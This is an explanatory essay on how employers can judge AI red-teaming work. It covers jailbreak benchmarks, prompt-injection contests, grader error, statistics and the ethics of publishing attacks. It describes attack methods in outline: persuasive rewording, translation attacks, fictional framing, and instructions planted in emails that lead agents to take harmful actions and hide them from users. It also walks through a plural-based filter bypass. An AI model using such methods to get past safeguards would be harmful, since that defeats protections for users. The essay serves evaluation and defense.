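Breaking a small, older model probably no longer shows much about a candidate beyond an ability to run published code. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight published attack methods on three small models that anyone can download. In one method, a second model rewords a harmful request to make it more persuasive. It succeeded on all 50 test requests against Vicuna, on 36% against Qwen3 and on 22% against Llama 2, according to a grader that scores how specific and convincing each answer is. The same model wrote the prompts and graded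 the answers, which may have inflated these rates. But when the researchers sent Llama 2 each request 100 times with the wording unchanged, it still gave at least one answer that the same grader counted as harmful for half of the requests.

Reusing attacks also takes little effort. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on Gray Swan's agent challenge, reports that attacks from the contest succeeded against most models nearly 100% of the time within ten queries. They also worked on models that had not been in the contest. Someone with a collection of these attacks can break a new model without devising a new attack.

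The best-defended models are harder to break. In a later Gray Swan competition, contestants succeeded in only 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and FAR.AI's price estimates suggest that a universal jailbreak of some leading models costs more than most job-seekers can spend. Attacks on these models are also becoming more automated. The AI Security Institute says its misuse red team has published an automated attack algorithm called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. But specialists designed it, and a candidate who designed something comparable would show the research ability that the team advertises for. Even when automation makes an attack easy to run, building the tool can still be strong evidence of a candidate's ability.

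In capture-the-flag contests, a conventional form of security competition, players break into deliberately flawed systems to retrieve hidden text strings called flags. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) notes that the US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook have run such contests to find recruits. For *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) asked the organisers of a beginners' contest about their AI policy and were told that language models weren't much help. The researchers then ran an AI agent on the challenges as an experiment, and it solved twenty of them in under ten minutes. At another event, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Two of the remaining three required playing a video game on a physical console and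 persuading the organisers in person.

At least one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI models in a single event. When money can buy a result, the result may reflect a candidate's budget rather than their ability. Companies that accept flaw reports from the public have faced a related problem, because they have received large numbers of machine-generated reports.

Macaulay and colleagues argue that organisers can't decide whether to allow AI until they decide what a contest is for. They run a university's competition programme, and their evidence is mostly observation plus three interviews, but the argument carries over to hiring. Red-teamers use AI at work, so an employer may not mind if a candidate used it to get a result. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a contest that still separated people, but partly by how well they used AI.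 Of the participants who rated themselves low on security expertise but high on AI, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of those who rated themselves low on both, 85% completed one challenge or none.

### Telling skill from persistence

A successful jailbreak may be weak evidence of skill, even when a person writes every prompt by hand. A prompt that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of working at least once in 100 independent tries. A prompt that works 10% of the time has about an 88% chance after only 20. If two testers each post a screenshot of one success, an employer can't tell from the screenshots who wrote the better prompt.

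Competition totals have the same weakness. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe the Gray Swan contest that included Claude Opus 4.5. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to plant instructions that an AI agent would follow, and 8,648 succeeded. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. A few people supplied a large share of the successes, which the researchers attribute to skill. Either skill or long hours could produce a large total, and only each person's success rate would distinguish the two.

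Even the success rate depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. A candidate who quotes the higher figure leaves out most of the failures.

A good write-up lets the reader separate skill from luck. Suppose a candidate attacks the crossword chatbot, which must never reveal an answer, and suspects that its filter is too literal.

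| What to report | In the crossword example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis, written before the test | "The filter looks for the exact answer, so a plural will get through" | A theory invented to fit a lucky hit |
| The number of attempts, failures included | 18 successes in 60 tries for plurals, none in 60 for exact answers | Persistence that looks like skill |
| Replication | 16 successes in 60 new tries a week later | A fluke |
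| Transfer | Plurals also get through on other puzzles and on a rival newspaper's bot | A quirk of one prompt or puzzle |
| An explanation | If the filter wants exact matches, past tenses should get through as well, and they do | A trick that its author doesn't understand |
| A proposed fix | The filter compares word stems; plurals then fail, and ordinary hints still work | A wrong diagnosis, or a repair that ruins the product |

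Replicating successful attacks is worthwhile because they often fail the second time. Gray Swan reran a sample of winning attacks against the same models they had worked on before. On several models, including the Claude and GPT families, half or more worked again, but a sizeable share failed. The contest had tested each attack only once per model, so some of the recorded successes probably depended heavily on luck.

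An attack's transfer from one model to another is most informative when the second model is harder to beat. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the toughest model in the contest, had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One contestant wrote a template that succeeded, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. That would be hard to attribute to luck, though an employer would still want to know whether the contestant had invented the template or adapted a known one.

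An explanation is the easiest item to fake, since a language model can write a plausible one for any result. An interviewer can test it by describing a case that isn't in the write-up and asking what would happen. Someone who understands the flaw can predict the result and say how confident they are. Macaulay and colleagues make the related point that contestants who let AI do all the reasoning tend not to notice when the model gives them a confident wrong answer.

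### How well hiring tests predict performance

A jailbreak or an evaluation is a kind of work sample, a small piece of the job that a candidate does before being hired. Psychologists have studied for decades how well work samples and other selection methods predict job performance. They usually report a correlation, where 0 means no relationship with later performance and 1 means perfect prediction. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the best-known summary in 1998, in which work samples ranked highest. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) revised the figures, mostly downwards.

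| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 revision | Low-end estimate (about 90% of settings are higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that the test accounts for. For work samples, that share fell from about 29% to 11%.

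A follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), explains the change. Employers don't hire people who do badly on a test, so a researcher who studies only those hired sees a narrow range of scores, and the correlation comes out too low. Earlier researchers corrected for this by adjusting the figures upwards. They took the size of the adjustment from studies that had tested applicants and applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had chosen by other means and whose scores were hardly restricted, so the adjustment was much too large for those studies. Newer data also changed some of the estimates.

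Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, now have the highest average correlation with job performance. Their results vary more between settings, though, and at the low end they do slightly worse than work samples. The gap in average scores between Black and White candidates is smaller for structured interviews (0.23 standard deviations) than for work samples (0.67), which matters to an employer who wants a diverse team. Combining methods recovers most of the predictive power lost in the newer estimates. Across combinations of one to five common methods, Sackett and colleagues put the average correlation at 0.47, compared with 0.51 on the older figures.

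*Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), one reply to the revision, warns against reading such a table as a ranking, because interviews and work samples are methods, and an employer can use either to measure almost any skill. A structured interview about teamwork won't show whether someone can design an experiment. A portfolio also differs from the work samples in this research, because candidates choose which pieces to show, take as long as they like and work unsupervised. The 0.33 may therefore be too high for a jailbreak posted on a candidate's website, and is probably a better guide to an employer's own take-home task.

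No published study appears to compare red-teamers' attack records, or security competition scores, with how well the same people later did in a job. Related studies stop short of this comparison. Hasan Hadi Ladhidh (2026), of Iraq's Ministry of Interior, describes a contest that the ministry held in 2024 to recruit for its cybersecurity centre. It drew 367 applicants and sent 64 of them to a nine-hour final, where they solved only 7% of the challenges. He takes the low figure as confirmation that the contest filters well. The figure does confirm that the final was hard, but only the recruits' later work could show that the contest chose better than a lottery would have. In *Profiling cybersecurity competition participants*, Bashir, Wee and colleagues asked 588 people who had entered a large annual contest about their personality, interests and decision-making. The answers may help explain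 whom contests attract to the field.

A contest can also be too easy to show who is best. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes an AI-attack contest in which 72 players, roughly a third of the total, solved all 11 challenges, while many others solved very few. An employer could use that result to screen out beginners but not to choose among the 72.

The missing study would not be hard to start. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that when Anthropic recruited people to attack its classifiers, it asked applicants whether they were new to jailbreaking, hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters, and invited 405 of them. A company that kept such records, along with attack results and later performance reviews for the people it hired, could calculate the correlation itself.

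### A good evaluation, step by step

Someone who builds an evaluation makes a series of choices, and an employer can inspect each one. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues is a useful example because it describes most of its choices and where they fall short.

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they control and what they know. In the Gray Swan contest, the attacker could plant text in one item the agent would read, such as an email. The attacker had also seen the conversation so far, knew which harmful action to aim for, and got a single turn. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. They also asked for the vendors' extra filters to be switched off, which is another reason the results don't measure the odds of being hacked in practice.

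The tasks have to represent that threat. Each of the 41 scenarios had a harmless job for the agent, a place for the planted text, a harmful action, and criteria for success. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts when the agent was using tools such as email and 2.51% when it was writing code. The researchers suspect the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they were built from real transcripts. If so, part of the difference comes from how realistic the tasks were and would not show up in real use.

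The evaluator then has to try hard to draw out what the model can do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from Palisade Research, observes that studies have repeatedly reported a low score for a model, and later work has then drawn much better performance from it. Palisade responded by having teams compete for the best AI performance on the same tasks. In a test of safeguards, the effort goes into the attacks, which Gray Swan encouraged with $40,000 in prizes. A job-seeker can't match that, but can report the hours and money spent and the number of attempts, and present the result as a minimum.

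A score also needs a comparison, such as an earlier model, a group of people or the same requests without the attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the comparison as many tries as the attack. In their data, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when it received each plain request once, but it answered half of the requests harmfully when they were repeated 100 times. Anyone who compared a 100-try attack with a one-try baseline would therefore credit the attack with successes that came from repetition. In the same study, an attack that rewrote the prompt had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one based on a fictional story. After the researchers changed how many tries each attack got and how the rewriting searches ran, the rates were 16% for rewriting and 66% for the story.

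The grader determines whether an attack counts as a success. Gray Swan used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model to score the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. In most scenarios an attack had to pass both checks. The researchers based the pass mark of 7 on experience in earlier contests and say they did not test it on this data. The language model's scores depend on judgement, so they need more checking than the program's results.

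The result should then come with a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an attack succeeds in 12 of 100 independent trials. The best single estimate of its success rate is 12%, but chance could have produced the same count from a somewhat higher or lower rate. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For an observed rate *p* in *n* trials, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

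If an attack succeeds 12 times in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 20%. If a second attack succeeded 20 times in 100, its interval would run from about 13% to 29%, and a candidate who called it the better attack would be claiming more than the evidence supports. With 1,000 trials at the same 12% rate, the first interval would narrow to about 10% to 14%. Even if an attack never succeeded in 100 trials, a true rate of up to 3.7% would remain plausible.

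The formula assumes that trials are independent, and they often aren't. We learn less from ten prompts tried ten times each than from 100 different prompts. Dziemian and colleagues give an interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the tool-using agents, which is narrow because there were so many attempts. But the same few hundred people made all of them, often with small variations on one idea, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

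Finally, a good evaluator names in advance the decision that the result will inform. If the newspaper has agreed to release its crossword bot if fewer than 25% of attacks succeed, a result of 12 in 100 is good enough, because the whole interval lies below the limit. If the limit is 15%, the newspaper needs more trials. Anthropic's January 2026 advert for a *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* describes evaluations that run during a model's training and guide decisions about how to train it, so an unreliable result could do real damage.

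### When the grader is wrong

When an attack rarely succeeds, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most of the reported successes false, because the grader has so many failures to misjudge. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 10% of the failures as successes. In 1,000 trials, the grader counts 45 of the 50 real successes and 95 of the 950 failures. The reported success rate is therefore 14%, and about two thirds of the reported successes are false.

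If the error rates are known, the evaluator can calculate the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the observed rate, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here, that gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. A small error in the false-alarm rate can change this estimate considerably. If the false-alarm rate were really 12%, the same observed rate of 14% would imply a true rate of only 2.6%.

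Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a grader has a 10% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of reporting at least one success across ten failed attempts at the same request. An evaluator who counts a request as broken after any reported success could find that a perfectly safe model fails most of the test.

Early graders could count gibberish as a successful jailbreak. One method from 2023, for example, searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted it as a jailbreak if it found none. In 2024 Alexandra Souly and colleagues proposed StrongREJECT, which gives refusals a score of zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are. Other researchers that year studied apparent jailbreaks in which the model had made things up.

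Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the grading method matters by grading the same attacks in three ways. Translating requests into languages that models know poorly succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the refusal-phrase method, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. It ranked first of the eight attacks on the first two measures and last on the third. The researchers read one set of 50 answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The grading method made a similar difference in the Llama 2 experiment with 100 repeats, where the refusal-phrase method gave 100%, StrongREJECT scoring gave 50%, and one researcher's informal reading gave about 42%.

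The study tested three small models on 50 requests and was run only once, so it doesn't show how much the results vary. The graders also disagreed in the other direction. The trained classifier gave the fictional-story attack a success rate of zero, while StrongREJECT scoring gave it 37.3%, so neither grader is always stricter.

Newer graders can also undercount successful attacks. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes small general-purpose models that label a harmful answer as evasive because it is framed as a story or includes a disclaimer. Eight graders scoring the same set of answers produced success rates from 1.0% to 24.8%. A company that relied on the lowest figure could pass a vulnerable model as safe. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tries to separate the effect of the grading method from that of the grading model. It runs five of the six methods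 it compares on the same underlying model, chosen because it doesn't refuse to read harmful text.

Large organisations haven't solved the problem either. MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks, tested several combinations of graders and chose the best-balanced one. That combination still missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, according to the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). MLCommons had tuned it to miss as few hazards as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms. At those error rates, the graders would flag about 40% of answers from a model that gave hazardous answers 5% of the time, and about 47% from one that gave them 20% of the time. MLCommons therefore warns against treating the rates as precise, and grades each system by comparison with a fixed reference. It also notes that trained people find these answers hard to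 judge and often disagree.

As of October 2026, a success rate from an automatic grader is, on its own, weak evidence about a model and even weaker evidence about the candidate who reports it. With little effort, a candidate can make the evidence much stronger by reading a random sample of the answers, including some that the grader rejected, and publishing how often the grader was wrong. An employer can learn a lot from whether a candidate thought to do this.

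### Weighing an attack against an evaluation

An attack is more direct evidence than an evaluation that a candidate can find flaws. One working jailbreak proves that a flaw exists, without any statistics. If the attack is new and the target was well defended, few people could have produced it. An evaluation made entirely of known attacks doesn't show that its author can find flaws, however carefully the author measured the results.

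An attack shows much less about a candidate's skill at measurement. The person who found it may not know how often it works, whether it is worse than last year's flaw, or whether the developer's fix worked. In its evaluations advert, Anthropic asks for experimental design and statistical analysis, and lists red-teaming methods only among the things strong candidates may also have, alongside psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. A leaderboard position would help an applicant there very little, but a small evaluation with a sensible baseline and a checked grader would show much of what the job requires. Other people can also rerun the evaluation, which makes exaggeration easier to catch.

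Good measurement still depends on some skill at attacking. A poor attacker who builds a careful evaluation will get a low success rate with a confidence interval around it, and may conclude that a weak model is safe. The interval accounts for chance, but not for attacks the author failed to think of. For a job testing safeguards, an employer should probably want some sign of both skills, even if one is much stronger.

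Judgement is harder to see in either kind of work. In an attack, it shows in the choice of target and in an honest account of how much harm the flaw could do. In an evaluation, it shows in the threat model, the decision to stop testing, and the claims the author decides not to make. AI can now write much of the code for an evaluation, so these choices probably reveal more about the candidate than the code does. Interviewers can ask about them directly, and the hiring research gives some reason to ask every candidate the same planned questions.

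A candidate who has found one good attack can often turn it into an evaluation. The person who got plurals past the crossword filter could write 100 test requests, send each with and without the trick, check the grader by hand, and run the set again after the newspaper changes its filter. The newspaper would then know whether the change had worked, and an employer could see how the candidate tests an idea.

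## What separates defensive red-teaming from building attack tools

A red-teamer and a criminal can write the same jailbreak. The better way to tell defensive work from the making of attack tools is to ask how much a finding adds to what attackers can already do and, if it adds a lot, who received it and whether a fix followed. People usually look at what the author intended, what the author made, or how the author handled it, but each of these criteria misclassifies some ordinary cases.

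An attack tool is code, prompts or instructions that let someone else carry out an attack with little further work. Each of these five cases involves something that might count as one:

- A government team builds automated attack tools and shares its findings with developers.
- A company publishes an open-source scanner such as garak or PyRIT, free programs that automate attacks on a language model and record which ones succeed.
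- Someone posts a working jailbreak for a live model on social media.
- A researcher sells a jailbreak to a broker, who resells it to a customer.
- Academics publish a benchmark of hazardous questions, which tests what a model knows about subjects such as biological weapons.

### Judging by intent

Red-teaming is defined partly by its purpose. A locksmith who picks a lock to show a customer how weak it is makes the same movements as a burglar, but with a different intent. Intent also affects what people do after finding a flaw, because someone who wants it fixed has a reason to tell whoever can fix it. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute says it attacks leading models to help governments understand the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

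The social-media post shows why intent isn't enough. Suppose the poster sincerely wants to shame the company into repairing its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that bad actors could still use a powerful jailbreak to collect dangerous information before the developer patches it. The harm depends on what readers want, which the poster can't control.

In June 2026 a well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny claimed to have got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports the company's reply that it had found no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. If Anthropic was right, the post did little damage, whatever Pliny's motives were.

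Well-meaning institutions can help attackers too. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think-tank CNAS, describes the AI Security Institute's published attack method as the start of a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. It doesn't cite any criminal who has used the method, so the harm may be small, but the Institute's good intentions don't guarantee that.

Employers also can't observe intent, and anyone can write "for research purposes only" above a jailbreak. A candidate who waited weeks for a fix before publishing, giving up the attention an immediate post would have brought, has provided better evidence of good intentions. But this evidence only covers how the candidate handled the finding.

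### Judging by the thing made

Other people can inspect a prompt or a program, and it stays in circulation after its author loses interest. Some artifacts are also plainly more useful to attackers than others. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists what AI researchers can release, from basic insights through detailed results and code to easy-to-use tools. Less capable attackers gain most from the code and tools, because they couldn't have built them from a description. A rule that red-teamers may describe attacks but not build them would therefore prevent some harm.

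A tool's power doesn't determine whether the work behind it is defensive. The AI Security Institute, a government team, advertises for people to develop "advanced automated attack tooling", and the results are probably more powerful than most of what appears on social media. The work is still defensive because a safeguard tested only against weak attacks is largely untested, and the Institute passes what it finds to the developers.

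A researcher could send the same jailbreak, word for word, to the developer's bug bounty or to a broker, and an employer could not tell from the text where it had gone.

The risk of publishing a benchmark of hazardous questions depends largely on its content. The questions may reveal what experts consider dangerous without teaching anyone how to do it, but an answer key might teach that. Authors can publish only the harmless part, or only the results. As of late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published scores from 17 benchmarks, including tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and kept the test items private. Gray Swan says this is to keep the items out of training data, since a model trained on the test can get a misleading score. Keeping the items private also keeps them away from attackers, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality.

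### Judging by how the author handles it

Handling covers who authorised the work, who receives it, what the author withholds and whether a fix follows. Authors control most of this, and an employer can often check it. The government team and the social-media poster deserve different judgements even if they have found the same jailbreak, because the team reports it to people who can repair the model, whereas the poster tells everyone at once.

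How a flaw is handled also separates selling it to a broker from reporting it for a bug bounty. A company that runs a bounty buys a flaw to fix it, whereas a broker's customer normally wants the flaw to keep working, and the purchase becomes worthless once the developer finds out. Secrecy and money can't explain what is objectionable about the sale, because bounties are also private and paid. A broker who passed every jailbreak to the developer would in effect be running a bounty. A sale to a police force acting lawfully might be legal, but the researcher would still have supplied an attack tool.

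An open-source scanner that only repeats well-known attacks is acceptable because of what it contains. It gives attackers little they didn't have, and it gives a small firm without a red team a way to check its chatbot. Judging the scanner only by how it is handled would miss this. Its publisher doesn't know who will download it, withholds nothing and can't point to a particular fix that will follow, so by those standards it is no better than the social-media post. If the maintainers added a new jailbreak for a live model before telling the developer, releasing the update would amount to posting the jailbreak.

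Careful handling can also fail. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security teams use to imitate an attacker inside a company's network. According to a blog post, *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), its seller verifies buyers, yet most of the Cobalt Strike servers visible on the internet were running cracked copies. The post uses this example to argue against restricting such tools. Restrictions may still delay some criminals or deter others, but anyone who builds a powerful attack tool should plan for a leak, however carefully they choose the first recipients.

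### Anthropic's four classes of cyber use

Anthropic has to apply distinctions like these whenever someone asks Claude Fable 5 for help with computer security. In July 2026 it described four classes of request that its classifiers are meant to distinguish. The classes cover what people ask the model to do, whether or not they use a jailbreak.

| Class | Examples | Anthropic's reasoning | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
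|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; moving stolen data | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; red-teaming; bug bounties; writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw | Security professionals do this daily, but it imitates a real attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
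| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Mostly helps defence | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; analysing malware; teaching | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

Whether an activity falls in the prohibited class depends mainly on what it is. Anthropic concedes that this rules out some legitimate work, since defenders regularly do some of the prohibited things, such as evading antivirus software. It prohibits them anyway because they can do so much harm and are often used in real attacks.

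For high-risk dual use, Anthropic relies on context, which it defines as "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A penetration tester and a thief may both try to break into a bank's server, but only the tester has the bank's permission. The principle is sound, but a classifier can't yet apply it, because anyone can claim to have a client's permission and the classifier has no contract to check. Anthropic therefore blocks professionals along with criminals, and the work it blocks includes red-teaming. An employer can check authorisation more easily, by asking a candidate who authorised a test and then contacting that person.

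Finding software flaws appears in two of the classes. Anthropic treats it as high-risk when other widely available models couldn't find the flaw, and as low-risk when they could. A task can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model, even though the person asking still wants the same thing.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic makes the same comparison with existing tools in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published in the same post. It is working on the scale with members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to a less restricted model for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which outlined the scale a few days earlier, names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among those partners. It cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's 0-to-10 scale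 for software flaws, as a precedent for the scale.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level.

| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
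|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many different offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the jailbreak into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
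| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows hacking. The capability gain score is lower if the model produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the ones that work. Ease of weaponization depends on how much the attacker needs to know about prompting language models.

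If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's examples, a harmless SQL injection exercise like those in common tutorials. At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

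Assessors can use their discretion to raise the calculated level but never to lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates the role of existing tools with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it, the capability gain would have been large. Someone who jailbroke a model to do the same thing today would gain nothing, because every scanner now detects the flaw, so the result would be CJS-0.

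Publishing a jailbreak can also raise its rating on the scale. Suppose a specialist spends months finding a jailbreak and reports it in confidence. It scores 0 for discoverability. If she then posts it online, it gets the full score on that axis. The other three scores stay the same, so the total rises, possibly enough to move the jailbreak up a level. However, a jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 even if she posts it.

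This could mislead employers if candidates start quoting severity levels in their portfolios. Two people could find equally powerful jailbreaks, and the one who posted hers carelessly could get the higher rating. An employer using the scale as evidence of skill would need to see the separate scores, because a high capability gain suggests an important finding, while a high discoverability score may only mean that the candidate published it.

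0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scoring system that runs from 0 to 10 and bases 40% of the score on how many companies and models a jailbreak affects. Anthropic's proposal has no axis for this, although each affected company has to fix its own models.

### Who should grade a jailbreak

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (July 2026) raises the objection that companies would be maintaining the system for grading flaws in their own products. Anthropic had just assessed a flaw in its own model, Fable 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way past the model's safeguards, and the US government's response was an order that led Anthropic to suspend it for over two weeks. Anthropic tested the technique, found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and concluded that the jailbreak was minor. It may well have been right, but it had a strong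 interest in that conclusion.

The rule that discretion can only raise a level partly answers this objection, since nobody at the company can lower the total afterwards. But the company still uses judgement when it scores the four axes, and a score of zero for capability gain is enough to make the rating CJS-0. To get that rating for a dangerous jailbreak, a company would only have to argue that existing tools could do the same.

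It is at least possible to check that argument. Anyone who has the jailbreak can run the same request on other models and compare the answers. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, should do this. They would reproduce each reported attack, test it on models from across the industry and rate it on four axes of their own:

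- universality, which is how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on;
- depth, which is whether it works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent;
- unlocks, which is how dangerous the material is, and whether people could get it elsewhere;
- diffusion, which is how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Governments have interests too, and officials who had just restricted a model might not want to find that the flaw was trivial. Resilient Cyber prefers an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP's scoring system for AI flaws was then at version 0.8, and the article's author discloses that he is one of its founding members.

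In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published the first version of a common framework for jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the framework grades a jailbreak by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A shared standard makes it harder for one company to invent a convenient one. But the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*), so the objection that AI companies set their own standards still stands. Who owns the scoring rules probably matters less than whether someone independent can rerun the attack.

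Even an honestly assigned severity score would leave out much of the risk. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. It also cites research that found ranking software flaws by CVSS severity alone measured risk no better than choosing at random.

### When publishing an attack helps defenders

Whether to publish an attack at all is an older question that has divided researchers in several fields. Shevlane and Dafoe offer the most useful theory, which starts with what attackers would have done without the publication. Some would have discovered the method themselves or learned it from other attackers, so publication makes little difference to them. Others couldn't use it even after reading about it. Publication helps the people in between, who can apply the method but couldn't have discovered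 it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

How much a published attack helps attackers depends on what the author releases. Suppose 100 people want to cheat at a newspaper's crossword by getting answers out of its chatbot. Ten could work out that asking for plurals beats the filter, 40 more could use the trick after reading a description, and the remaining 50 would need a ready-made program. Publishing a description would therefore help 40 people cheat, and publishing a program would help 90. The newspaper can repair its filter from the description, so the program adds little except a convenient way to retest.

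Defenders benefit from publication only if they didn't already know about the problem and can do something about it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people will work on a solution afterward, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

Their answers differ from field to field:

- Software flaws often favour publication. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves.
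- Locks are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.
- Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium is very useful for making a bomb and no use at all for building a better bunker.

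Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common defense that someone else would soon publish the same thing, because everyone in a field could use that excuse.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. The main reason is that AI misuse often exploits the way people live. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can patch the habit of trusting a familiar voice. The paper leaves out the general benefits of open science, so publication might be worthwhile overall even where it harms security.

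They were writing in 2020, mostly about fake text and voices. A jailbreak is a different kind of problem because the model's owner can often repair it, so their conclusion may not apply to jailbreaks, although their questions still do.

### What computer security learned from releasing its tools

Security professionals have argued for years about offensive security tools, programs testers use to imitate attackers. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) summarises the two sides. Critics say anyone who releases such a tool is doing criminals' development work for them. Supporters say the tools train newcomers and let defenders test their own systems. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, adds the critics' point that attackers who had to write their own tools would at least have to pay for them. He observed that there was very little evidence for either view.

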